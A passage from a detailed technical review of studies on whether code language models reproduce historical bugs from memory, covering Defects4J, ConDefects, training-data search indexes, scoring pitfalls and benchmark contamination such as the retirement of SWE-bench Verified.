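| Codex Davinci | 26.3% | 13.4% | 60.2% | 1.96 |
| Codex Cushman | 22.3% | 10.8% | 66.8% | 2.06 |
| PolyCoder 2.6B | 23.2% | 12.4% | 64.4% | 1.87 |
| CodeGen 350M | 21.9% | 11.3% | 66.7% | 1.94 |
| CodeGen 16B | 25.4% | 19.5% | 55.1% | 1.30 |

The figure of "twice as often" is about right for most of these models but not for the largest CodeGen. Guo and colleagues also tested the smallest CodeGen on Defects4J, where its output matched slightly more fixes than bugs, so the ratio depends on the bugs and the scoring as well as on the model.

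Jesse and colleagues read 401 of the Davinci completions that matched neither the bug nor the fix, to check for equivalent code written differently. They judged 14 equivalent to the bug and 19 to the fix. If those rates hold for all 10,180 unmatched completions, the ratio of bugs to fixes falls from 1.96 to about 1.75.

### What added comments changed

Jesse and colleagues also tried adding information to the prompt. In the main version, a separate model called CodeTrans read the corrected line and some code around it and wrote a comment, which went above the cut. These are the results for Davinci:

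| Added to the prompt | Bugs | Fixes | Bugs per fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4,452 | 2,267 | 1.96 |
| A comment generated from the fix | 5,329 | 5,149 | 1.03 |
| A comment generated from the bug | 6,072 | 3,880 | 1.56 |
| A request to fix bugs in the function | 6,228 | 4,814 | 1.29 |
| The bug and the fix, labeled as such | 6,565 | 6,055 | 1.08 |

The comment from the fix more than doubled the number of fixes, but it can also reveal part of the answer. The comment from the bug is a fairer imitation of a programmer who misunderstands something and describes the plan before writing the code. It also lowered the ratio, although Codex wrote 1,620 more bugs than without a comment. Any description of the missing code makes a match with either version more likely. The last row is the most surprising, because the prompt contained the right answer, labelled "Fixed Java", and Codex still wrote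 the bug more often.

### Fixes that add something

The balance between bugs and fixes varies greatly with the type of mistake. The next table uses Davinci's results with comments generated from the fix, because the published counts by type for the results without comments don't add up to the total.

| What the fix does | Pairs | Fixes written | Bugs per fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds an alternative condition ("or") | 1,024 | 67 | 6.07 |
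| Adds a further condition ("and") | 1,054 | 121 | 3.88 |
| Passes more arguments to a method | 1,498 | 147 | 3.89 |
| Changes a number | 1,628 | 318 | 1.24 |
| Changes a variable or other name | 3,363 | 1,132 | 0.97 |
| Calls a different method | 5,136 | 2,115 | 0.73 |
| Calls the method on a different object | 814 | 382 | 0.51 |

In the first three rows, which make up 21 percent of the pairs, the fix adds something the programmer had left out. In the other pairs, Codex wrote about 3,900 bugs and 4,800 fixes, so with these comments the surplus of bugs comes entirely from omissions. For mistakes like `p1`, in the last row, Codex wrote the fix twice as often as the bug.

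Some of the surplus may come from the scoring. If the bug is the condition `x` and the fix is `x && y`, a completion containing the whole fix also contains the text of the bug. Jesse and colleagues don't explain how they counted such cases. A completion with a different extra check, such as `x && z`, would presumably count as the bug even if the code worked.

### Searching for both versions in the training data

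Developers had fixed all the bugs by February 2019, and OpenAI collected Codex's training data in 2020 and 2021. Devanbu (2023), who worked on both studies, concluded in a talk that Codex had been trained on the fixed code and still reproduced the bugs. But copies of the buggy code can survive long after a fix, and nobody outside OpenAI could check which versions were in the training data.

Al-Kaswan and colleagues therefore chose models whose training code came largely or entirely from the public dataset The Stack v2. They tested three sizes of StarCoder2, SmolLM3 from Hugging Face, and Mellum from JetBrains, which was also trained on some undisclosed data. They had few models to choose from. Only two of the 50 best models on one leaderboard had public training data, and both were versions of StarCoder2.

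The Stack v2 takes up 68 terabytes, so the researchers searched a 90-gigabyte index of it, made with a method that Marone and Van Durme describe in *Data Portraits* (2023). The software splits each file into consecutive strings of 50 characters, not counting spaces and line breaks. For each string, it calculates several positions in a long row of zeros and sets them to one. To look up a string, it calculates the string's positions in the same way and checks them. If any of them is still zero, the string isn't in the index. If all are one, it probably is, though other strings may have set those positions by chance. The index can't show which file a match came from.

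Since the stored strings start at every fiftieth character, a query of exactly 50 characters would usually straddle two of them and find nothing. A query is certain to contain one complete string only if its length is at least

50 + 50 − 1 = 99

Most of the buggy code was shorter than that, so the researchers padded it equally on both sides with the surrounding code. They counted a version as seen if its score was at least 90 percent. Most scores were close to 0 or 100 percent.

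### When the bug matches a copy of the fix

A match covers only 50 of the 99 characters, and those 50 may be the same in the buggy and fixed versions. For example, in Mockito bug 34, which isn't in this study, the buggy line is `if (m instanceof CapturesArguments) {`, and the fix adds a second condition before the closing bracket.

The buggy line has 33 characters without spaces, so the query adds 33 on each side. The versions first differ at character 65 of the query. When the training data contains only the fixed file, a stored string can still match the query if it ends before that point. This happens for 15 of the 50 places where the string could begin, so the chance that the index will wrongly mark the bug as seen is 30 percent. For a query about the fix, the difference is near the middle, so the chance of wrongly marking the fix as seen when the data contains only the buggy file is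 only about 2 percent.

For a short snippet of length *ℓ* in the middle of the query, a match is guaranteed to cover about (*ℓ* + 1)/2 characters, or half the snippet, not the minimum of (99 − *ℓ*)/2 given in the paper. A change at the end of the snippet is therefore the easiest to miss.

The padding can also hide real exposure, because the query won't match another project that has the same faulty line with different code around it. Long stretches of standard code cause the opposite error, a match without real exposure, because this kind of index doesn't filter out common snippets. *StarCoder* (2023) notes the same limitation in an earlier index.

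### The four exposure groups

The search divided the pairs into four groups. For each pair, the researchers had the models write five completions of up to 64 tokens, with only the preceding code as a prompt. They show how often the models wrote bugs and fixes in bar charts and compare the rates in words, so the last column ranks the rates instead of giving percentages.

| Found in The Stack v2 | Pairs | Share | Average commits before the fix | How often StarCoder2-7B wrote only the bug |
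|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither version | 11,286 | 67% | 4,735 | Least often |
| Only the fix | 2,335 | 14% | 6,373 | In between |
| Both versions | 2,169 | 13% | 9,328 | Nearly as often as for "only the bug" |
| Only the bug | 1,109 | 7% | 14,152 | Most often |

According to the index, a collection published in 2024 contained 3,278 of the bugs, or 19 percent, at least five years after developers had fixed them. Devanbu's assumption that a model trained after the fix has seen the fixed code is therefore unsafe.

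In every group, the models wrote the bug more often than the fix. They wrote the bug most often when the data contained only the bug. Having only the fix in the data raised the fix rate modestly for StarCoder2 and hardly at all for SmolLM3. The three sizes of StarCoder2 gave similar results.

"Wrote only the bug" means that at least one of the five completions matched the bug and none matched the fix. This exaggerates the imbalance. If a model writes the bug in 20 percent of its completions and the fix in 10 percent, the rates for five completions are

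only the bug: 0.9⁵ − 0.7⁵ = 42%

only the fix: 0.8⁵ − 0.7⁵ = 16%

A ratio of 2 has become 2.6.

Chance matches in the index probably have the opposite effect, making exposure look less important than it is. The index has a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent, but a 99-character query contains 50 strings to look up. If the rate applies to each string, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or about 5 percent. Each of the "only" groups could therefore include several hundred pairs with neither version in the data, a large share of a group of 1,109.

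### A better score for the fix, but more bugs

Al-Kaswan and colleagues also recorded the probability that the models gave each token of the real bug and fix. They reduced these probabilities to a single score in several ways and counted how often the fix scored better. These are the results for StarCoder2-7B:

| Score | Only the fix seen | Only the bug seen | Both seen | Neither seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
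| Lowest token probability | 68% | 78% | 73% | 76% |
| Highest token probability | 58% | 70% | 65% | 63% |
| Geometric mean | 62% | 44% | 51% | 57% |
| Arithmetic mean | 60% | 38% | 49% | 54% |

The model favours the fix whatever it has seen if we judge by the lowest probability, but favours whichever version was in its training data if we judge by either mean. SmolLM3 shows a similar contrast. It favours the fix in 79 percent of the "only the bug" pairs by the lowest probability and in 44 percent by the geometric mean.

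The researchers interpret the first result as a sign that the model "knows" the fix should be more probable, although sampling still produces the bug. But none of these scores is the probability that the model will write the whole text, which is the product of all the token probabilities. Here is an invented case in which the bug takes two tokens and the fix takes four:

| | Token probabilities | Lowest | Geometric mean | Whole text |
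|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug | 50%, 20% | 20% | 32% | 10% |
| Fix | 40%, 40%, 40%, 40% | 40% | 40% | 2.6% |

The fix has a higher lowest token probability and a higher mean than the bug, yet the model will write the bug about four times as often. Fixes in this dataset are longer on average, so the models are less likely to write them exactly. The sampling settings can add to the effect. At each step, the software kept only the most likely tokens, up to a combined probability of 95 percent, so a fix that needs one very unlikely token could never appear.

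The lowest probability is also a strange sign of correctness, because it favours the fix more often when the model has seen only the bug. Length may be part of the reason. A longer text has more chances to include an unlikely token, and the fix was the longer version in 59 percent of the "only the fix" pairs, compared with 48 percent of the "only the bug" pairs. Length can't explain why the highest probability shows the same pattern, since extra tokens tend to raise it.

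Mellum's scores are less reliable. Perplexity is 1 divided by the geometric mean, so both measures must always rank the same version ahead. For Mellum's "only the bug" pairs, the paper reports the fix ahead in 58 percent of cases by perplexity but 47 percent by the geometric mean. In the "both" and "neither" groups, all of Mellum's other figures are identical to StarCoder2-7B's. This looks like a copying error, and it weakens the paper's argument that the two models behave almost identically despite Mellum's extra data.

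How exposure affects the scores also depends on the type of bug. Where the fix changed a number, Mellum's geometric mean was higher for the fix in 87 pairs and for the bug in 31 when only the fix was in the data. When only the bug was in the data, it was higher for the bug in 102 pairs and for the fix in 56. The lowest probability separated far fewer of these pairs (27 to 8 and 11 to 10), presumably because the least likely token is often one that both versions share. Where the fix changed an operator such as `>=`, all the models favoured the fix regardless of exposure. Where it added or removed a `!`, they favoured the bug even when only the fix was in the data, but Mellum's result is based on only 23 pairs.

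### Whether exposure is the cause

Exposure and copying are correlated in these results, but the four groups contain different bugs. The bugs in the "only the bug" group had lasted three times as many commits as those in the "neither" group. A mistake that looks natural may go unnoticed for longer, which gives it more time to spread into training data. A model may also be more likely to write such a mistake even without having seen it. Similarly, Jesse and colleagues found that the bugs Codex reproduced had lasted a median of 265 commits, compared with 106 for those where it wrote the fix.

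The change in the geometric mean is better evidence for memory, because it compares two versions of the same code after the same prompt. Compared with the "neither" group, the fix's share was 13 percentage points lower when only the bug was in the data and 5 points higher when only the fix was. Natural-looking bugs could still account for part of the 13 points. Running the same pairs through a model that hadn't trained on The Stack v2 or similar code would help check this. If that model also wrote the most bugs in the "only the bug" group, exposure couldn't be the main reason.

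Memory of these particular passages can't explain all the copying, since the models also wrote more bugs than fixes where the index found neither version. Some of that excess may come from copies the index missed. It only detects matches of at least 50 identical characters in a row, so one renamed variable or reworded comment can hide a copy.

Common coding habits probably explain more of it. Programmers usually write the short form of a condition or method call first and add the special case only after something goes wrong. A model that has learned the usual form will also leave out the special case, even if it has never seen that file. In Codex's results by type, the surplus of bugs came from fixes that add a condition or an argument, which fits this explanation.

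The code above the gap may also fit the buggy version better than the fixed one. The programmer may have misunderstood something several lines earlier, and Dinh and colleagues found that models seldom adapt to an earlier mistake. In other cases, as in JFreeChart's legend method, the code above fits both versions. Al-Kaswan and colleagues acknowledge that the preceding lines may allow several valid completions. Infilling would have shown the models the code after the gap too, but they didn't use it because SmolLM3 doesn't support it and the largest StarCoder2 does it poorly.

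## Checking a result on newer or different bugs

If models copy old bugs from memory, they should copy far fewer bugs they have never seen. Researchers can test this with a cross-dataset check, which repeats the experiment on a second collection of bugs. Guo and colleagues did this with ConDefects.

A second collection differs from the first in more than its date. The contest programs in ConDefects also differ from library code in length, authorship and kinds of bug. Any of these differences could raise or lower a model's score, and their effects can cancel out. Suppose a model reproduces the historical bug in 20 percent of the tasks from an old collection, and half of those copies come from memory. On new code that is equally predictable, the rate should fall to 10 percent. But if the new lines are shorter and more conventional, the model might still write the bug 20 percent of the time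 by prediction alone. Researchers who saw the same rate twice could then wrongly conclude that memory played no part in the first result.

A check on different bugs is easier to interpret when the two sets differ in fewer ways. IntroClass, a set of students' faulty C programs, has also been translated into Java, whereas Defects4J and ConDefects have no matched versions of this kind. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Large Language Models in Automated Program Repair*, had four open models try to repair 297 bugs in each version. The best model, DeepSeek-Coder, correctly repaired 135 in C and 125 in Java, and the weakest, LLaMA-2, repaired 16 and 5. The programs do the same things in both versions, so differences in programmer or type of bug can't explain the gaps.

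### The ConDefects results

Guo and colleagues ran two of their seven models, GPT-4o and Gemma, on 1,899 tasks from ConDefects. The table shows these results next to those from Defects4J.

| | GPT-4o, Defects4J | GPT-4o, ConDefects | Gemma, Defects4J | Gemma, ConDefects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct-identical | 151 | 212 | 34 | 145 |
| Correct-close | 26 | 330 | 88 | 262 |
| Bug-identical | 152 | 117 | 18 | 112 |
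| Bug-close | 32 | 450 | 102 | 465 |
| Non-compliant | 185 | 790 | 304 | 915 |
| All correct / all buggy | 177 / 184 | 542 / 567 | 122 / 120 | 407 / 577 |
| Exact share of buggy lines | 82.6% | 20.6% | 15.0% | 19.4% |

They conclude that the two collections show similar patterns and that the problem therefore isn't specific to old code. The even split between correct and buggy lines held up for GPT-4o but not for Gemma, which wrote 170 more buggy lines than correct ones. That gap is far too large to be due to chance if the two were equally likely.

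It is less certain that Gemma does worse on ConDefects than on Defects4J. Its share of correct lines was 9.0 percentage points lower on ConDefects, with a margin of error of 7.0 points that assumes all the tasks are independent. They aren't, because the 1,254 Java programs in the first edition of ConDefects came from only 477 contest tasks, and people attempting the same task often make the same mistake.

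GPT-4o's even split is also less stable than it looks, because on ConDefects it comes from two opposite gaps that happen to cancel. Its exact matches favoured the fix by 212 to 117, while its near matches favoured the bug by 450 to 330, and each gap is too large to be chance. On Defects4J, the exact matches were split 151 to 152. The near matches are weaker evidence because they depend on the similarity score.

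The high rate of copying did not replicate on ConDefects. For the two models together, exact copies made up 55.9 percent of the buggy lines on Defects4J and 20.0 percent on ConDefects. GPT-4o accounts for almost all of the drop. Guo and colleagues don't discuss the drop, although copying is one of their main findings.

GPT-4o matched one of the two versions exactly in 55.5 percent of the Defects4J tasks and 17.3 percent of the ConDefects tasks. Gemma's rate rose from 9.5 to 13.5 percent, which is evidence against the idea that contest code is simply harder to match exactly because of its odd variable names and personal habits. We would expect this pattern if GPT-4o remembered a lot of Defects4J and little of ConDefects, but also if something was wrong with its run on Defects4J, where its output was unusual in other ways too. A fresh run on the same 546 tasks would help to decide between these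 explanations.

The check included no normal lines, so only the Defects4J results support the claim that bug-prone lines are harder to complete. The text also contains some errors. It lists 577 "buggy or non-compliant" lines for Gemma, but 577 is the number of buggy lines alone, and adding the non-compliant lines brings the total to 1,492. It gives a range of 24.54 to 61.00 percent for the non-compliant rates, but the two models' rates were 41.6 and 48.2 percent. The 61.00 percent figure is StarCoder2's rate on Defects4J.

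### Whether the contest bugs were new to the models

Guo and colleagues describe the ConDefects code, which dates from October 2021 to September 2023, as less likely to be in the models' training data. The dates give little support to this claim for the models they tested. *Repair Ingredients Are All You Need* (2025), a study of program repair, puts the end of GPT-3.5's training data before September 2021. Ramos and colleagues list cutoff years for several of the other model families, and De Koning and colleagues give a cutoff month for GPT-4o.

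| Model | Training cutoff | First edition of ConDefects | Tested on ConDefects |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | September 2021 | All newer | No |
| CodeGen | 2022 | Partly newer | No |
| CodeLlama | 2023 | Mostly or entirely older | No |
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | All older | Yes |
| StarCoder2 | 2024 | All older | No |
| Gemma, first version | Not documented, released in 2024 | Probably mostly older | Yes |

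GPT-4o could therefore have seen every program in the first edition, though probably far less often than the Defects4J bugs. So the check compares code that is common online with code that is rare there but that the model may still have seen.

GPT-3.5 would have been a better choice, because Wu and colleagues built ConDefects from programs written after its training cutoff. On Defects4J, 51 percent of the buggy lines GPT-3.5 wrote were exact copies of the original bugs. If that share had stayed near 51 percent on ConDefects, memory of the particular bugs couldn't have explained the copying.

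It is also unclear which programs the researchers used. They say their experiments cover only Java, but they used 1,899 programs, and the first edition has only 1,254 in Java. They may have used the June 2024 edition, which has 2,045 Java programs, and dropped 146 whose fixes add or delete code. Or they may have included Python programs by mistake. If they used the newer edition, at least 645 of the tasks came from the 2024 update, and many of those presumably date from after GPT-4o's cutoff. Someone could then compare GPT-4o's results on older and newer bugs by sorting the existing results by date.

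### New collections with old code

A newly published collection of bug fixes can contain much older code. To build GitBug-Java, Silva and colleagues started from 66,042 Java projects on GitHub and could run the tests of 1,363. They searched 51,276 commits from January to October 2023 and collected 199 fixes. The fixes were all new at the time, but Jsoup and Traccar, which supplied 110 of them, started in 2009 and 2012. Only 517 of Traccar's 8,292 commits dated from 2023. Ramos and colleagues found 39 percent of GitBug-Java's projects in version 2.1 of The Stack, even though that version leaves out code whose owners had objected.

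In a repair test, this means that a model may have been trained on the project's code but not on the fix, much as many programmers know a project before they fix a bug in it. The problem is worse in a completion test. Suppose somebody wrote a faulty line in Traccar in 2016 and corrected it in June 2023. If a model's training data ends in 2022, it may include several versions of the file with the bug, but it cannot include the correction. Someone who selects bugs by the date of the fix would treat this one as new to the model, but it belongs to the group in which Al-Kaswan and colleagues found the most copying, where the training data contained only the bug.

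For completion tasks, the faulty line also has to be newer than the model's training cutoff. This is easier to ensure with contest programs, because nobody could write the faulty or fixed version before the organisers published the task.

SWE-bench Lite, a selection of 300 SWE-bench tasks, is another example. It appeared in 2023, but its fixes go back as far as 2017. CodeGen, the oldest model that Ramos and colleagues tested, showed unusually high familiarity with the benchmark's files.

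A better approach is to test each model on bugs fixed after its training data ends. *Repair Ingredients Are All You Need* does this with a collection called RWB, which has two parts. The part for GPT-3.5 contains fixes from after October 2021, and the part for DeepSeek-Coder contains fixes from after March 2023. DeepSeek-Coder was trained on GitHub code from before February 2023, so those fixes are new to it. But the two parts contain only 44 and 29 single-function bugs. With 29 bugs, a success rate of 50 percent has a margin of error of 18 percentage points.

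Such collections also go out of date. *CausalRepair*, published in August 2026, still presents GitBug-Java as a set of recent bugs, though most of the fixes were more than three years old by then. It reports repairing 73 of the collection's 132 single-function bugs. *RepairBench* (Silva and Monperrus, 2024) ranks leading models on both Defects4J and GitBug-Java. Newer models added to such a ranking are more likely to have seen GitBug-Java, so a rising score on it could reflect either better models or more exposure.

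### Results across several collections

Repair programs did better on Defects4J than on other bug collections even before language models arrived. In *Empirical Review of Java Program Repair Tools*, Durieux, Madeiral and colleagues (2019) ran 11 tools on 2,141 bugs from five collections. These tools had no training data that could have contained the answers.

| Collection | Bugs | Some tool's patch passed the tests | Attempts that ended in an error |
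|---|---|---|---|
| Defects4J | 395 | 47.3% | 21.1% |
| QuixBugs | 40 | 30.0% | 4.3% |
| IntroClassJava | 297 | 20.9% | 1.2% |
| Bugs.jar | 1,158 | 14.9% | 65.0% |
| Bears | 251 | 10.0% | 52.6% |

Durieux and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that developers had debugged and tuned their tools on Defects4J. Of the 24 tools they found in the literature, 22 had results on it. The errors partly support this explanation. If we leave out attempts that ended in an error, DynaMoth patched about 20 percent of the bugs in both Defects4J and Bugs.jar, so errors can account for its whole gap. They can't account for all of ARJA's, because it still patched 22 percent in Defects4J and 4 percent in Bugs.jar.

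They suggest two other causes. Defects4J may contain more bugs of the kinds these tools can repair, and its cleaned-up buggy versions may make the work easier. For example, the stored buggy version of Closure Compiler bug 51 already includes `isNegativeZero`, a method the programmer added as part of the fix, so a tool or language model only has to call it.

A high score on Defects4J is poor evidence of contamination by itself, because developers may have fitted their system to this familiar collection of bugs by adjusting its settings, its prompts and the scripts that run the tests.

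The comparison by Sun and colleagues shows how much the set-up matters for language models. They allowed 200 attempts per bug on Defects4J but 30 on ConDefects. Their data on when the correct patches appeared make it possible to estimate the Defects4J results for 30 attempts:

| Model | Defects4J, 200 attempts | Defects4J, first 30 | ConDefects (Java), 30 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B | 19.5% | 14.9% | 22.6% |
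| StarCoder 15.5B | 17.8% | 17.6% | 13.3% |
| CodeLlama 7B | 15.3% | 15.1% | 8.9% |
| LLaMA-2 13B | 7.7% | 7.5% | 1.2% |

With equal attempts, DeepSeek-Coder did better on the contest bugs in ConDefects than on Defects4J, and the other three models did worse. DeepSeek-Coder's training data runs into 2023, so it could include many of the contest programs, whereas StarCoder's ends in 2022. Exposure could explain the difference, but the prompts also differed. Each Defects4J prompt had two worked examples, one of them from the same project, while each ConDefects prompt had one general example. When the researchers removed the ConDefects example, CodeLlama's repairs fell from 50 to 28, and DeepSeek-Coder's only from 127 to 118. The weaker models may have done worse on ConDefects simply because having one fewer example hurt them more.

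The four models repaired between 0.9 and 5.7 percent of the bugs in BugsCpp, a collection from C and C++ projects. Sun and colleagues attribute the low rates to difficulty with other languages, but their own example suggests that function length also matters. None of the models could repair a BugsCpp bug that closely resembles bug 51 from Commons Lang but is in a function of 166 lines instead of 51. In all of the study's collections, the models had more success with short functions.

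Campos and colleagues compared how 13 models did on Defects4J and on collections of JavaScript, PHP and Python bugs. Given one attempt and only the buggy function, nine of the models did best on Defects4J for fixes that change one continuous piece of code. The researchers then reran six of the models on a sample of 100 bugs from each collection that also included fixes in several places. Five of the six had done best on Defects4J in the first experiment, but only two did on the new sample with the same prompt. When the researchers added the failing tests to the prompt, only Claude 3.7 Sonnet still did best on Defects4J.

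An advantage that depends so much on the choice of bugs and the prompt is hard to explain by memory alone. The Python scores were low because most of the models often made mistakes with indentation, which Python uses to mark which lines belong together. Gemini 2.0 Flash made few such errors and had the best Python score in the first experiment.

### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 Python tasks that most companies had used to advertise their coding models. The best score had risen from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models.

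Its engineers audited 138 tasks that an earlier model, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 runs. They found serious faults in the tests or description of 82 of them (59.4 percent). Those 82 tasks make up 16.4 percent of the whole collection, so a model without inside knowledge would be unlikely to score much above 84 percent.

GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a parameter named `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't specify. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had added such a parameter in about version 4.1. The 31 tasks add 6.2 percentage points to its score, slightly more than the gain of the previous six months. GPT-5.2 may have solved some of them by luck, but a difference of a few points between two models could clearly come from memorization.

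OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about every task to see whether they remembered it. GPT-5 had the fix and the tests, and up to 15 turns to draw out details. A separate model checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much. In one case, Gemini 3 Flash received only a task's identifier and produced both the description and the exact change. OpenAI reports selected examples but not the share of tasks that each model remembered, so nobody can correct the old scores for memorization.

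OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead of SWE-bench Verified. Its 1,865 tasks come from public, held-out and commercial code, according to Tessl's company blog post *OpenAI moves beyond SWE-bench Verified as coding benchmarks saturate*. OpenAI had questioned models about SWE-bench Pro tasks and found fewer and milder signs of memorization than on Verified, and no model could recite a complete fix.

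OpenAI withdrew the recommendation within the year in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimating that about 30 percent of the tasks were broken. The best score on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. OpenAI's stated reason is faulty tasks, not contamination, but the two are hard to separate. Leaving aside broken tasks whose weak tests let incomplete solutions pass, roughly a quarter of the public tasks have faults that should make a good solution fail. With a score of 80.3 percent, the best model must have passed some of these anyway. It may have worked out the hidden requirement from the surrounding code, found the fix in leftover commits, or remembered it.

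The possible remedies each have a cost:

- **Code under restrictive licences.** The first version of The Stack took only code whose licence allows reuse with few conditions, so it would leave out a test built from other code. Nothing physically stops a company from training on that code, though.
- **Private code.** Models are much less likely to have seen it, but outside researchers can't inspect the tasks for faults like those in SWE-bench Pro.
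- **Newly written tasks.** OpenAI now favours tasks that experienced developers write specially for testing. Such tasks contain no historical bugs, so they can't show whether models repeat them.
- **Regular updates.** Researchers can add recent fixes every month and test each model only on those from after its cutoff.

The last of these suits research on past bugs best, but it needs a steady supply of new bugs. *GitBug-Actions* (2023) describes the software used to build GitBug-Java, and others can use the same software to build new collections. The software found about 20 usable fixes for each month of 2023. A success rate of 50 percent on 20 bugs has a margin of error of 22 percentage points, and with a full year's 240 bugs the margin is still 6 points.

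### Comparing two models across three periods

Testing one model on bugs from before and after its training cutoff isn't enough to measure contamination, because the later bugs may be harder or easier. Testing a second model with an earlier cutoff on the same bugs can show how much of the change in score comes from the bugs themselves.

Suppose a developer has an older model with training data up to the end of 2023 and a newer one with data up to the end of 2025. Researchers collect 1,000 bugs from each of three periods. A bug counts only if somebody both wrote the faulty line and corrected it within the period. Both models complete the same lines from the same prompts, without internet access. In this invented example, they reproduce the historical bug exactly at these rates:

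| Period | Which model could have seen the bugs | Older model | Newer model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–2023 | Both | 11% | 13% | 2 points |
| 2024–2025 | Only the newer one | 7% | 14% | 7 points |
| 2026 | Neither | 5% | 7% | 2 points |

The newer model's rate falls by 7 points after its cutoff, from 14 to 7 percent. It would be tempting to attribute all of this to memory. But the older model's rate also falls, from 7 to 5 percent, and it had seen neither group of bugs. The bugs of 2026 must therefore be harder to reproduce by ordinary prediction. The estimated effect of exposure is

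(14 − 7) − (7 − 5) = 5 percentage points

The 2-point gap in each of the other two periods arises because the newer model is better at predicting code. If the gap were 2 points in one period and 6 in the other, the models would differ in some way that depends on the period, and the estimate would be unreliable.

With 1,000 bugs per period, the margin of error on the 5-point effect is about 3.4 points. With 200, it is 7.6 points, too wide to distinguish the effect from zero. These margins treat each result as independent. Including several bugs from the same project would widen them, while testing both models on the same bugs would probably narrow them.

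The newer model was also trained on the rest of each project's code from 2024 and 2025, which may help it predict names and coding habits. To measure this effect, the researchers could also test the models on lines from the same files and dates that nobody has corrected. If exact matches with those lines also rise by about 5 points, the increase comes from general familiarity with the projects rather than memorization of the bugs. The researchers should also count exact matches with the fix, because exposure could raise the match rates for both the bug and the fix and leave the balance between them unchanged.

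The rule that a bug must begin and end within one period leaves out bugs that survive for many years, which have the most time to spread into training data. Longer periods would include more of them, but would require models whose cutoffs are further apart.

At 20 fixes a month, GitBug-Java's method would take more than four years to collect 1,000 bugs. Completion tasks don't need a test that triggers the bug, so a keyword search through commit messages, like the one used to build ManySStuBs4J, could find enough bugs much sooner, but it would also include some changes that didn't fix a bug.
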